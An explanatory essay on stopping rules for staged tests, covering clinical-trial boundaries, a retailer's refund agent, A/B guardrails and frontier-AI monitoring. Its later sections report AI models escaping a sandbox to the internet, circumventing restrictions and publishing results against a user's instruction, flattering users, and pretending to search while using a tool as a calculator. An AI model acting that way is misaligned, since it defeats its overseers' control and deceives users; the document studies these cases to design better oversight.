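The calculation for the second row takes only the agents that had three errors or fewer after 100 requests and adds up the probabilities that errors in the next 100 bring their total to six or more. The two extra reviews raise false stops from 3.4% to 4.8%, but with them, 59% of bad agents stop by request 200.

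A stricter first review catches more bad agents but also wrongly stops more sound ones. With a limit of three errors in the first 100 requests, the review would stop 58% of bad agents and 8% of sound ones. With a limit of five, it would stop 18% of bad agents and 0.4% of sound ones.

Reviewers can also count errors every day without adding any false stops, if the limits stay at four errors up to request 100, six up to 200 and seven up to 300. A count of errors never goes down, so an agent that reaches four by request 60 will still have at least four at request 100. A running percentage can go down, so checking it every day can add false stops. Seven errors in 300 requests is 2.3%, but a rule to stop whenever the error rate so far exceeds 2.3% would end the test after a single error in the first 42 requests. That happens to a third of agents with a true error rate of 1%.

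Like the running percentage, a significance test is more likely to give a false alarm the more often researchers check it. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) calculates the overall chance of a false alarm when researchers repeatedly compare two equally good treatments as results come in, with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each look. The overall chance is 14% after five looks, 19% after ten and 37% after 100.

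Pocock also surveyed 40 cancer trials. Investigators had examined interim results in 33 of them, yet 22 of the 38 investigators who answered a question about stopping rules had none.

### Boundaries for planned reviews

A stopping boundary spreads the permitted 5% chance of a false positive over all the reviews. The table compares three common boundaries for a trial with five equally spaced reviews. Each entry is the threshold that the p-value must fall below for the trial to stop at that review. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatments were equal.

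| Review | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% | 5% |

Pocock's boundary requires the same strength of evidence at every review. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary is nearly impossible to cross at first and close to that of an ordinary test at the end. Haybittle and Peto's boundary requires a difference of about three standard errors at every interim review, which leaves the final test almost unchanged.

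Trials mostly use the O'Brien–Fleming boundary. Of 68 trials in *An Investigation of the Shortcomings of the CONSORT 2010 Statement*, 24 did not disclose their boundary, and 27 of the other 44 used O'Brien–Fleming or a close imitation. Its caution about stopping early makes sense when the question is whether a drug works, since early results are erratic and trials that stop early for benefit exaggerate that benefit. The same caution is harder to defend when the question is whether a treatment causes harm. *A randomized control trial to compare mortality*, a study of blood transfusions for cancer patients in Uganda, chose such a boundary because it avoids early termination, but terminating early would be right if one type of blood were killing patients.

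*The NICU Antibiotics and Outcomes (NANO) trial*, which compares antibiotics with a placebo in premature babies, shows how much harm can occur without crossing the stopping boundary at an early review. At the first review, after a third of the babies have enrolled, the boundary for harm is a p-value of 0.025%. If each group had 150 babies and 22 in one group had a bad outcome, 49 in the other group would need to have one to cross the boundary. The monitoring board may recommend stopping sooner over unexpected safety concerns, and it probably would with numbers like these.

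The Haybittle–Peto boundary is easy to explain and hardly affects the final analysis. *Statistical analysis plan for the stepped wedge clinical trial Healing Right Way* describes an Australian trial whose monitoring committee could recommend stopping if serious adverse events exceeded those under normal care by three standard errors. But the boundary is strict. If the refund test were longer and had an interim review at request 300, a limit three standard errors above the expected three errors would be nine. An agent with a 3% error rate would reach that limit only 54% of the time.

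For counts of harm, Martens and colleagues give these boundaries as formulas. Let *p₀* be the tolerable rate, *n* the cases so far, *N* the planned total and *c* a constant that sets the overall rate of false stops. The test stops when the number of events reaches

Pocock: n p₀ + c √(n p₀(1 − p₀))

O'Brien–Fleming: n p₀ + c √(N p₀(1 − p₀))

Pocock's limit and O'Brien and Fleming's both add a margin to the expected count, *n p₀*. Pocock's margin grows as cases accumulate, while O'Brien and Fleming's stays the same. The retailer expects one, two and three errors by its first, second and third reviews, so a constant margin of four gives limits of five, six and seven. Growing margins of three, four and five give limits of four, six and eight. The last column below assumes that reviewers count daily and without delay.

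| Limits at 100, 200 and 300 requests | False stops | Detection at 3% | Average errors by a 3% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 throughout | 3.4% | 79% | 6.6 |
| 5, 6, 7 (O'Brien–Fleming shape) | 3.9% | 80% | 5.9 |
| 4, 6, 8 (Pocock shape) | 3.4% | 73% | 5.5 |
| 4, 6, 7 | 4.8% | 81% | 5.3 |

The Pocock shape misses more bad agents but stops the others sooner, so fewer customers or patients are harmed. Martens and Logan (2024), in *Statistical rules for safety monitoring in clinical trials*, found the same trade-off in simulated trials and recommended Pocock's rule for monitoring harm, or a Bayesian rule that is similarly strict early on.

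A year later, Martens and colleagues got a different result in new simulations that also used data from patients still under observation. Pocock's rule detected the least and was among the worst for the number of patients harmed. At least half of its permitted false stops were used up on the first tenth of the patients, when there was little to detect, so its limits had to be lenient afterwards. No boundary is best for every test, and both papers recommend simulating the candidates at several true rates before choosing.

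Reviews rarely happen exactly when planned. Lan and DeMets solved this with alpha spending, in which the plan sets a schedule for how much of the 5% the reviewers may have used by each fraction of the test. Halfway through, a schedule that imitates O'Brien–Fleming allows about 0.6 of the 5 percentage points, and one that imitates Pocock allows about 3.1. If a review comes early, the reviewers calculate the boundary from the amount the schedule allows by then. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* confirms that the number and timing of reviews can change during a trial as long as the schedule is fixed. This flexibility is valuable when monitoring harm, because a worrying report may call for an extra review. But the timing should not depend on the trend in the count under review, or the 5% no longer holds.

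Harms that appear late are also hard to count. If a complication can appear at any time in the 100 days after treatment, a patient who has had none by day 40 provides only partial evidence that the treatment is safe. Martens and colleagues count that patient as 0.4 of a case. When the treatment was much too dangerous, this method reduced the number of patients harmed by 15% to 22% compared with waiting for each patient to complete the 100 days. A retailer whose customers have 30 days to dispute a decision could weight recent requests in the same way, provided that it records disputes promptly.

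### Bayesian rules and tests that permit constant checking

A Bayesian rule starts with an estimate of the error rate and updates it with each result. The test stops when the probability that the error rate exceeds the tolerable level passes a cutoff. *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials* advises doctors to choose an acceptable and an unacceptable rate of toxicity, and then to adjust the cutoff by simulation, usually to between 80% and 95%, until the rule seldom stops a trial when toxicity is at the acceptable rate and usually stops it when toxicity is at the unacceptable rate.

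The people running the test don't have to do any of this mathematics. In the pancreatic cancer trial *PIONEER-Panc*, a Bayesian rule reduces to stopping a treatment if at least 5 of 10, 8 of 20 or 12 of 30 patients have a serious toxic reaction.

The retailer's limits can also be derived with Bayesian reasoning. Suppose the retailer starts with a belief equivalent to having seen one error in 100 earlier requests, and stops the test when the probability that the error rate exceeds 1% passes 93%. That probability is 95% after four errors in 100 requests, 97% after six in 200, and 95% after seven in 300. With one error fewer at any of these points, it is below 93%, so the limits are again four, six and seven errors.

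Some statisticians argue that repeated looks are less of a problem for Bayesian rules, since the probability is a fair summary of the evidence whenever one reads it. *Evidence‐Based Approaches to Quality Improvement* describes the question as unsettled and recommends simulation. The refund example suggests why simulation is the right answer, since the limits stop a sound agent 4.8% of the time whether or not we describe them in Bayesian terms. The real advantage of the Bayesian method is that it uses earlier evidence. The danger is that a team that believes strongly in its agent can choose a starting estimate that takes many errors to overturn.

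Always-valid tests limit the chance of a false stop, however often the testers check the results. They are based on a method Abraham Wald published in 1945. The retailer would start with a score of 1, multiply it by 3 for every forbidden refund (because such a refund is three times as likely if the agent's rate is 3% as if it is 1%), and multiply it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, for every other request. The retailer would stop the test if the score ever reached 20. If the agent's rate of forbidden refunds is 1%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, even if the test runs forever.

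The resulting limits are three errors in the first 17 requests, four in the first 72, five in the first 127, and eight in the first 291. Over 300 requests, the rule stops about 2.6% of agents with a 1% error rate and about 70% of those with a 3% error rate. It catches fewer of the 3% agents than the limits of four, six and seven do, because it reserves part of its allowance for false stops for a longer test. The lower detection rate is worth accepting only if the retailer may extend the stage, since the reserved part goes unused if the cap is fixed.

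Wald's original test also stopped early for good results, and it could continue indefinitely if the true rate lay between the two rates, as *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* recounts. Versions for safety monitoring stop early only for harm and have a maximum number of cases.

Pocock knew of no cancer trial that had successfully used a formal sequential design of this kind. Tumours took weeks or months to respond, and the organisers were too busy to watch the data constantly. Constant monitoring is easier in AI tests because software can update the score after every case, but somebody still has to judge each case promptly.

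### MASAI: a floor for breast cancer screening

Some harms show up as too few events, such as too few cancers detected in screening. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could choose which mammograms needed only one reader. The system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, all with access to the score. The risk was that a single reader would miss cancers.

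*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety check on the cancer detection rate. The screening programme normally found about five cancers per 1,000 women, and the researchers set the lowest acceptable rate in the AI group at three per 1,000. They planned to check the rate after 80,000 women had enrolled, half of them in the AI group, because they calculated that they needed this many to rule out the worst case with a power above 80%.

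The AI group did better than the floor required, and the trial continued. With AI, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

Both the floor and the timing of the check could have allowed serious harm. If detection in the AI group had dropped from five to three per 1,000, about 80 women would have had a cancer missed by the time of the check. The trial could have checked earlier, at 20,000 enrolments, when 50 detected cancers would be expected among the 10,000 women in the AI group at the programme's usual rate. A rule to pause at 38 or fewer would have had about a 5% chance of pausing the trial when detection had not changed. It would have caught a drop to three per 1,000 about 94% of the time, after about 20 missed cancers. This calculation treats the usual rate as known, and the results would have come some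 weeks late because recalled women need further examinations.

The minimum rate was also low. A rate of 3.5 in the AI group would have met it, even though a comparison with the other group's rate of 5.1 would have implied more than 60 missed cancers. The researchers would surely have noticed such a gap, but the written condition did not require them to act on it.

They did watch one faster measure throughout, the share of women recalled for further examination. A fall below the usual 2.1% could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers. The measure was described as the overall recall rate. If that combined both groups, a fall in the AI group from 2.1% to 1.5% would have appeared as a fall to only 1.8%.

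The number of cancers found also does not measure how dangerous they were. Radiologists found 60 in situ cancers with AI and 38 without. These cancers have not spread into surrounding tissue and some never would, so Lång and colleagues raised the possibility of overdiagnosis. A system could stay above the floor by finding more harmless cancers while missing aggressive ones.

Cancers that screening misses are found only when women fall ill between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results, which cover these interval cancers over two years. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports 82 among 53,043 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 among 52,872 in the comparison group (1.76 per 1,000).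 Screening caught 81% of the cancers in the AI group and 74% in the comparison group.

ecancer presents the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction. A gap of 11 cases is well within what chance could produce, and the trial was designed to show that AI was not much worse, with a margin of 20% more interval cancers. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) states the result more accurately. It is still good news for screening with this system and experienced radiologists. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so neither the floor nor the final comparison could reveal whether the system worked less well for some groups.

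### Estimating error rates before launch

To choose a limit, testers need to know what rate of harm is tolerable, and it helps to know what rate to expect. The rate under existing practice is a natural starting point for deciding what is tolerable. In *Eculizumab withdrawal and monitoring in atypical haemolytic uraemic syndrome (SETS aHUS)*, patients with a rare disease stopped taking a drug that has serious side effects. The researchers estimated the rate of serious events under normal treatment from 100 earlier patients, six of whom had one. They expected a rate of 12% after withdrawal, and consulted patients and carers on whether that was acceptable.

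Asking the people who would bear the harm is a practice worth copying. The 6% figure was uncertain, because six events in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%. The retailer would have the same problem if it found that staff had wrongly paid four of 400 past requests. The estimate would be 1%, but the true rate could be as low as 0.3% or as high as 2.5%.

A developer can estimate the expected rate by replaying old cases through the new system. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a large-scale version called Deployment Simulation. The company takes recent conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying information and the model's last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. Another model then grades the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The share of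 bad replies is the forecast. After release, the company checks it by grading real traffic in the same way.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often unwanted behaviours would occur after a model's release. Across about 1.3 million conversations with several versions of GPT-5, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been about 7 or 15. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates. Their worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search the web. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2.

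Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But among the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer than that assumption in eight. Such changes matter most for a stopping condition, because a limit based on the old model would be wrong.

Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real environment, which engineers can reduce. Rare events are a harder problem. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of one million.

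A forecast should not set the stopping limit by itself. If the retailer expects an error rate of 0.5% and tolerates 1%, it should keep the limit of seven errors, which an agent at 0.5% would reach less than once in 1,000 tests. If the real rate is ten times the forecast, the agent will reach seven errors 99% of the time. In the calculator example, the forecast implied 17 cases in the first million replies. With a limit of twice that, 34, the count would have reached the limit after fewer than 100,000 replies on average, showing early that the forecast was too low.

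The retailer could replay 2,000 old refund requests in an afternoon. But like a silent run, the replay would not show how customers respond to the agent, for instance whether people who are refused a refund argue, invent a new reason or try again the next day.

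## Arranging who watches, who can stop the test and how it restarts

The retailer's limits of four, six and seven forbidden refunds have no effect until someone confirms the errors and stops the agent from making payments. The plan has to assign both jobs. It also has to specify where unfinished requests go and what the team must show before the agent may make payments again.

### People and software

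Software should stop a test when a machine can measure the event and a false stop does little harm. The retailer's payment software could cut off the agent as soon as a reviewer enters the fourth confirmed forbidden refund, before any manager can argue that it was a special case. People are better at noticing harm that nobody thought to measure. The doctors who supervised AMIE's chats had to judge whether a patient was in distress, which is hard to reduce to a number.

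An automatic stop can fail without warning. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that on 20 September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run reached the public internet from a sandbox, a closed environment that should have prevented this. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it continued until staff ended it manually. The retailer should therefore rehearse the automatic stop as well as the manual one, by entering four fictitious errors and checking that the payments stop.

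Human reviewers fail too, as the inattentive safety driver in Tempe did. If they catch only two-thirds of forbidden refunds, an agent with a true error rate of 3% will appear to have a rate of 2%, and a rule that stops the test at seven errors in 300 requests will stop it 39% of the time instead of 79%. The retailer can estimate the share that reviewers catch by slipping 20 refunds it knows are forbidden into the review queue and counting how many they find.

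The test plan also needs to set aside staff time and computing power for monitoring. Reviewing thirty decisions a day at ten minutes each takes five hours. OpenAI's new safety monitoring takes 20% of computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

### Who may stop the test

One person can stop a test in seconds, while a committee takes longer but can weigh conflicting evidence. The independent committees that monitor clinical trials can meet every few months because the trials last for years. An agent that makes several payments an hour needs someone on duty who can stop the test without asking permission.

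Any one person should be able to pause the test, but restarting it should require more than one person. Flight crews follow the first part of this rule when they let anyone call "terminate". At the retailer, a mistaken pause means only that staff handle refunds for a few days, so even the newest reviewer should be able to pause the test. In a hospital, a mistaken pause could deprive patients of a useful tool, so a senior doctor might have to confirm or lift each pause within an hour. The system would stay off in the meantime.

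The power to pause a test does little good if people are afraid to use it. If a manager complains about every false alarm, reviewers will soon start waiting for more evidence before they pause, which defeats the purpose of setting the limit beforehand.

### Matching the response to the problem

Most problems do not warrant stopping the whole test, and people who have no milder option may do nothing. The table sets out graded responses to problems with the refund agent, with separate error limits for forbidden refunds and wrongful refusals.

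| Response | What triggers it | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | The error count is one below its limit: three by request 100, five by 200 or six by 300 | Reviewers tell the payments manager, who examines the errors that day |
| Block one action | The agent tries to pay more than $200 or to use a different card | The payment software, immediately |
| Pause | The error count reaches four by request 100, six by 200 or seven by 300 | The payment software; if it fails, the manager on duty within an hour |
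| Pause after one event | A customer sees someone else's order, or money reaches a new card | Any member of staff, immediately |
| End the test | The team cannot correct the fault, or the agent reaches a limit again after a restart | The payments manager |
| Withdraw the system | The same fault could affect customers outside the test | The head of customer service, who returns every affected service to its earlier version |

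Flags can be fairly frequent because they take little effort to handle. A sound agent with an error rate of 1% would trigger one in about 14% of tests for each kind of error. Blocked actions should also be counted separately, since one attempt to pay $240 may be an oversight, but ten in a day suggest that customers have found a way to get the agent to attempt such payments.

Staff have to be available to take over whenever the refund agent stops. The software should pass them each open conversation with its transcript and tell the customer that a person is taking over. Handling thirty daily requests at six minutes each would take staff three hours a day. The retailer has to keep those hours free until the test ends, because the manager will be reluctant to pause the agent if staff have been given other work.

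Stopping the system is not always the safest option. A refund can wait until morning, but nurses still need to know when a patient's condition is getting worse, so the plan for testing an AI alert system would need an older alarm that takes over as soon as the AI stops.

How much the pause covers also matters. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI restricted one model, Astra, to more secure environments in August 2026. The computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the difference. Shifting work to other models makes a pause less disruptive, but a fault those models share can continue in them. If the retailer's sales assistant runs on the same model as the refund agent, a trick that works on one may work on the other, so the pause may have to cover both.

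Before the test, testers should sort the system's possible actions by how fully they can be undone. The retailer can cancel a refund that its software has approved but not yet sent. Once the money has been sent, the retailer can only ask for it back. A short delay before sending refunds would therefore let the retailer cancel many forbidden ones. If the software reveals a customer's address to a stranger, the retailer can't undo the disclosure. Safeguards have to prevent actions like this, because even an instant stop would come too late.

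### Guardrail metrics in online experiments

Companies that run large websites have the most practice in stopping tests automatically. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns some users to a new version of a product and others to the old one, then compares the two groups. The company usually wants to improve one measure, such as sales, but it also watches guardrail metrics, such as page load time, that the new version must not make much worse.

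PostHog's *Guardrail metrics for A/B tests, explained* describes a test in which Airbnb hid the house rules at checkout. Bookings went up, but guests' review ratings went down. Airbnb's guardrail alerts go immediately to a group of stakeholders, who decide whether the test continues. This arrangement protects users best if the new version is off while the group decides.

Microsoft runs tens of thousands of A/B tests a year and sets a permitted range for each important metric. On its search engine, Bing, one alert goes out if the rate at which people click on a page falls by more than 5% and the excess over 5% is statistically significant. This is a stricter test than checking whether the rate has fallen at all.

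Suppose 40% of users normally click and the limit is a 5% relative fall, or two percentage points. With 19,200 users on each version, the standard error of the difference is about half a point. If the new version's rate is 2.5 points lower, the fall is five standard errors from zero, so it is almost certainly not due to chance. But it is only one standard error beyond the limit, and at the usual 5% significance level no alert goes out until the measured fall reaches about 2.8 points. With four times as many users, the standard error halves and the same 2.5-point fall triggers the alert.

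This method suits a company that wants few false alarms, but it sends an alert only when there is strong evidence that the new version has exceeded the limit. If the true fall were exactly 5%, a single check would trigger the alert only one time in 20. For a metric that measures harm to people, testers should set the permitted range well inside what they can tolerate. Microsoft does something similar for important reliability measures and may send an alert over a change of 0.1%.

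False alerts multiply when a team watches many metrics. If a company acted on every change that was statistically significant at the 5% level, 1,000 metrics that hadn't really changed would produce about 50 false alerts in each analysis. Microsoft uses the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alerts among all alerts. With 200 metrics and a permitted share of 5%, if only one metric has changed, it will trigger an alert only if its p-value is below 5% divided by 200, or 0.025%. A long list of unimportant metrics can therefore prevent an alert about an important one, so the most serious harms should have their own limits, outside the list.

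Microsoft ranks its alerts by severity. The lowest level may trigger only an email. For the two higher levels, Microsoft suggests adding an automatic response in case the people in charge miss the message, and its platform shuts down some experiments automatically. In another article on the platform, Microsoft recommends automated reactions because teams that run many tests cannot inspect every metric themselves.

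One of the alerts checks whether the test is splitting users as planned. If a company means to split 10,000 users evenly between two versions but finds 5,150 on one and 4,850 on the other, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 300 tests. Something has probably gone wrong with the assignment, and the comparison is unreliable whatever the other metrics show. In 2020, such an alert helped a Microsoft team discover that a new version was reading outdated device identifiers. The team corrected the fault and restarted the test.

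Guardrail metrics work much less well in small tests. If the retailer split 300 requests evenly between the agent and staff, the standard error for the same 40% rate would be almost six points, so a two-point fall would be too small to detect. Reviewing individual decisions and counting the errors works better at that scale.

### How much happens before a halt takes effect

An agent that takes 20 actions a minute takes about 12 in 35 seconds and 1,200 in an hour. The number of actions between a failure and the halt is

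rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt)

OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a system that tracks and stops the models running on the company's research infrastructure. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, not counting the time it takes to notice a problem and make that decision. OpenAI also built it to stop all model output if the system itself goes down, so that agents don't keep running when nobody can stop them.

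In the September incident that Stan reports, an alert went out about 12 minutes after the agent first reached an outside service. A staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, but the run didn't end until about two and a half hours after the alert. The table applies an assumed pace of 20 actions a minute to that timeline and to three faster ones.

| Arrangement | Failure to alert | Alert to halt | Actions before the halt |
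|---|---|---|---|
| As in September 2026 | 12 minutes | 2½ hours | 3,240 |
| A person decides after 3 minutes, and the halt takes 35 seconds | 12 minutes | 3 minutes 35 seconds | 312 |
| The alert itself starts a 35-second halt | 12 minutes | 35 seconds | 252 |
| The same, with an alert after one minute | 1 minute | 35 seconds | 32 |

A working switch would have prevented about 90% of the actions. Once the switch works, most of the remaining time goes to detecting problems, so a faster halt adds little. Testers should therefore make sure the switch works first, and then try to notice problems sooner.

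When the switch works, detecting a problem usually takes longer than halting the system, and the retailer is typical. At 30 requests a day, about four more requests get through in the hour the manager has to cut off payments. The reviewers have until the end of the next working day, so they can be up to 60 decisions behind. An agent with a 3% error rate would make nearly two errors, on average, in those 60 decisions. Reviewing on the same day would halve the backlog, while cutting the manager's hour to 35 seconds would stop about four more requests at most.

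The best place for the switch is where the system's actions take effect. Stan notes that experts doubt a single switch can shut down a large model, because such models run in many data centres designed to keep working when one part fails. The retailer only has to revoke the agent's access to payments and customer records, not shut down its supplier's model.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

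In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of why the company's checks didn't prevent the release.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers who tried it by hand said it felt "slightly off". They were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look specifically for flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

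OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' unease. The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had added the same kind of rating to the update's training. If a model has learned to seek approval, a test that measures approval will make that fault look like an improvement.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version. That took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. Using a quick partial remedy before the slower complete one was a good graded response. But the company had taken about three days to notice the problem, and a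 rollback could not undo any decisions people had already made on the model's advice.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If OpenAI had limited the update to 1% of them that weekend, at most about five million people would have used it. But a smaller release would not have been enough by itself. OpenAI had already run a small test with real users and misread the result, so it also needed a way to measure flattery and a limit on how much was acceptable.

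Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add evaluations for sycophancy and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release.

These are improvements, but the central promise doesn't specify how much unease is enough to block a launch. A more precise rule might be to hold a launch when two testers independently report the same concern, until someone has measured it. That would have delayed the April update by perhaps a week or two while engineers built a test for flattery.

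### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

A year later the company handled a test more cautiously. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. Earlier models tended to give up when they met a restriction. OpenAI paused access to the new one because it often kept trying and sometimes got around the restriction, which the tests before deployment had not revealed.

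Stopping a test may do little to undo what the model has already done. In one case, a user had told the model to share its results only inside the company, but it posted them on a public website where people compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other competitors had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The information was harmless, but if the post had contained a customer's medical history, closing it would have done just as little to retrieve the information.

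During the pause, OpenAI turned the failures it had observed into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each seem acceptable can add up to an unacceptable result. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if it was a false alarm.

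Before the restart, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

OpenAI was right to test the fix on the original failures and to return to limited access. The evidence is harder to judge, because OpenAI did not publish the number of replays or the share of unwanted actions caught, and its own staff decided which misses were minor. The monitor's alarms also go to the person who wants the task finished, who has a reason to dismiss them as false. A simple improvement would be to send the second alarm in any session to someone else.

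Some failures should rule out a restart. Stan reports that after the September incident, OpenAI paused the training, testing and tool use of its most capable models and said it would not resume training the model involved.

### Conditions for a restart

The team should write the resume conditions before the test begins, because after a pause it will be under pressure to make up for lost time. Four conditions cover most cases. In the table's example, the refund agent reached its limit of four errors at request 90, and in three of the four errors the customer had claimed that a staff member had already promised the refund.

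| Resume condition | What the retailer must show |
|---|---|
| The team has found the cause | The agent accepts such claims without checking the staff's notes, and the team can reproduce the error |
| The fix works on the original failure | The corrected agent refuses in 20 replays of each of the three conversations, and in 50 new versions of the claim |
| Exposure returns to a smaller stage | The agent handles 100 requests, at no more than 15 a day and $100 each |
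| Someone outside the team agrees | An internal auditor, who has no stake in the agent, reads the evidence and signs the decision |

The replays need repeating because an AI system can respond differently to the same conversation. OpenAI cautions that its replays would not always reproduce the original behaviour. Suppose the uncorrected refund agent gives in to the claim in 30% of replays. A single refusal after the fix would be almost no evidence that the fix worked, since the old agent refuses 70% of the time. The old agent would refuse nine times in a row 4% of the time (0.7⁹), and 20 times in a row less than once in 1,000. The 50 new versions test whether the fix works beyond the three sentences that exposed the weakness. By the rule of three, if the agent refuses all 50, it probably gives in to no more than about 6% of similar claims.

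A fix can also introduce new errors, such as making the agent refuse customers who were promised a refund. The corrected agent should pass the original entry conditions again before it handles real requests.

About 5% of sound agents will reach one of the limits by bad luck, and their errors may have no common cause. For these cases, the plan can replace the first two conditions with a test on 400 past requests that the agent hasn't seen, and allow a restart if the agent makes no more than seven errors. An agent with a 1% error rate would pass about 95% of the time, and one with a 3% rate about 9% of the time. The auditor should decide whether the team can use this option, because a team that hasn't found the cause will be tempted to blame bad luck.

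The 90 requests before the pause still count towards the cap of 300. Of the remaining 210, 100 belong to the smaller stage and 110 to the original one. The retailer could pay out at most $50,000 over the whole test, made up of $18,000 before the pause, $10,000 in the smaller stage and $22,000 after it. This is within the finance director's limit of $60,000.

The error count, however, restarts at zero because the corrected agent is a new version. The retailer could pause it at three errors in the first 100 requests or five across all 210. These limits would pause a sound agent about 11% of the time and an agent with a 3% error rate about 80% of the time. They are stricter at the start than the original limits, which is reasonable for a system that has already failed once.

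If the count resets after each restart, a team could keep restarting until its agent passed by luck. About 19% of agents with a 3% error rate would pass the full stage under the original limits. If the fixes did not lower the error rate and every restart repeated that stage, 34% would pass within two attempts and 47% within three. The retailer's plan therefore allows one restart. If the agent reaches a limit again, the payments manager ends the test, and any later version has to begin with a silent run under a new plan.

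## How AI labs and evaluators set conditions for testing frontier models

The retailer can let its refund agent make a few mistakes and count them, but developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, can't do that when the harm they fear is a biological weapon or an attack on essential infrastructure. They base their conditions on what a model can do, and try to measure that before the public can use it. In the summer of 2026, these tests caused incidents outside the laboratory, so evaluators now need entry and stopping conditions for their tests too.

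### Thresholds, safeguards and holding back

A developer's frontier safety framework names capabilities that would make severe harm more likely, the safeguards that a model with those capabilities needs, and the conditions under which the developer will hold the model back. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies as of December 2025. Nine define capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. The policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do all three. Only Cohere's policy has neither kind of halting condition.

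The table gives examples of thresholds for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. The Anthropic entry comes from version 2.2 of its policy, and the Google DeepMind entry from version 3.0 of its policy. All twelve policies provide for updates, so the wording can change from one model to the next.

| Company | Name of the threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability Threshold | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such a weapon |
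| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with having no generative AI |
| OpenAI | High | Give novices meaningful help with a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI | Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without a person |

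The fixed baselines in the Google DeepMind and OpenAI entries matter because they can reveal increases in risk that build up over several models. If a company compared each new model only with the previous one, each small increase could look harmless. But if ten successive models each raised a novice's chance of success by a tenth relative to the previous model, that chance would end up about 2.6 times as high as it was at the start.

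OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets different requirements for its two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. OpenAI can therefore release a model that crosses a threshold if it considers the safeguards good enough. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for Astra's release but did not cancel it.

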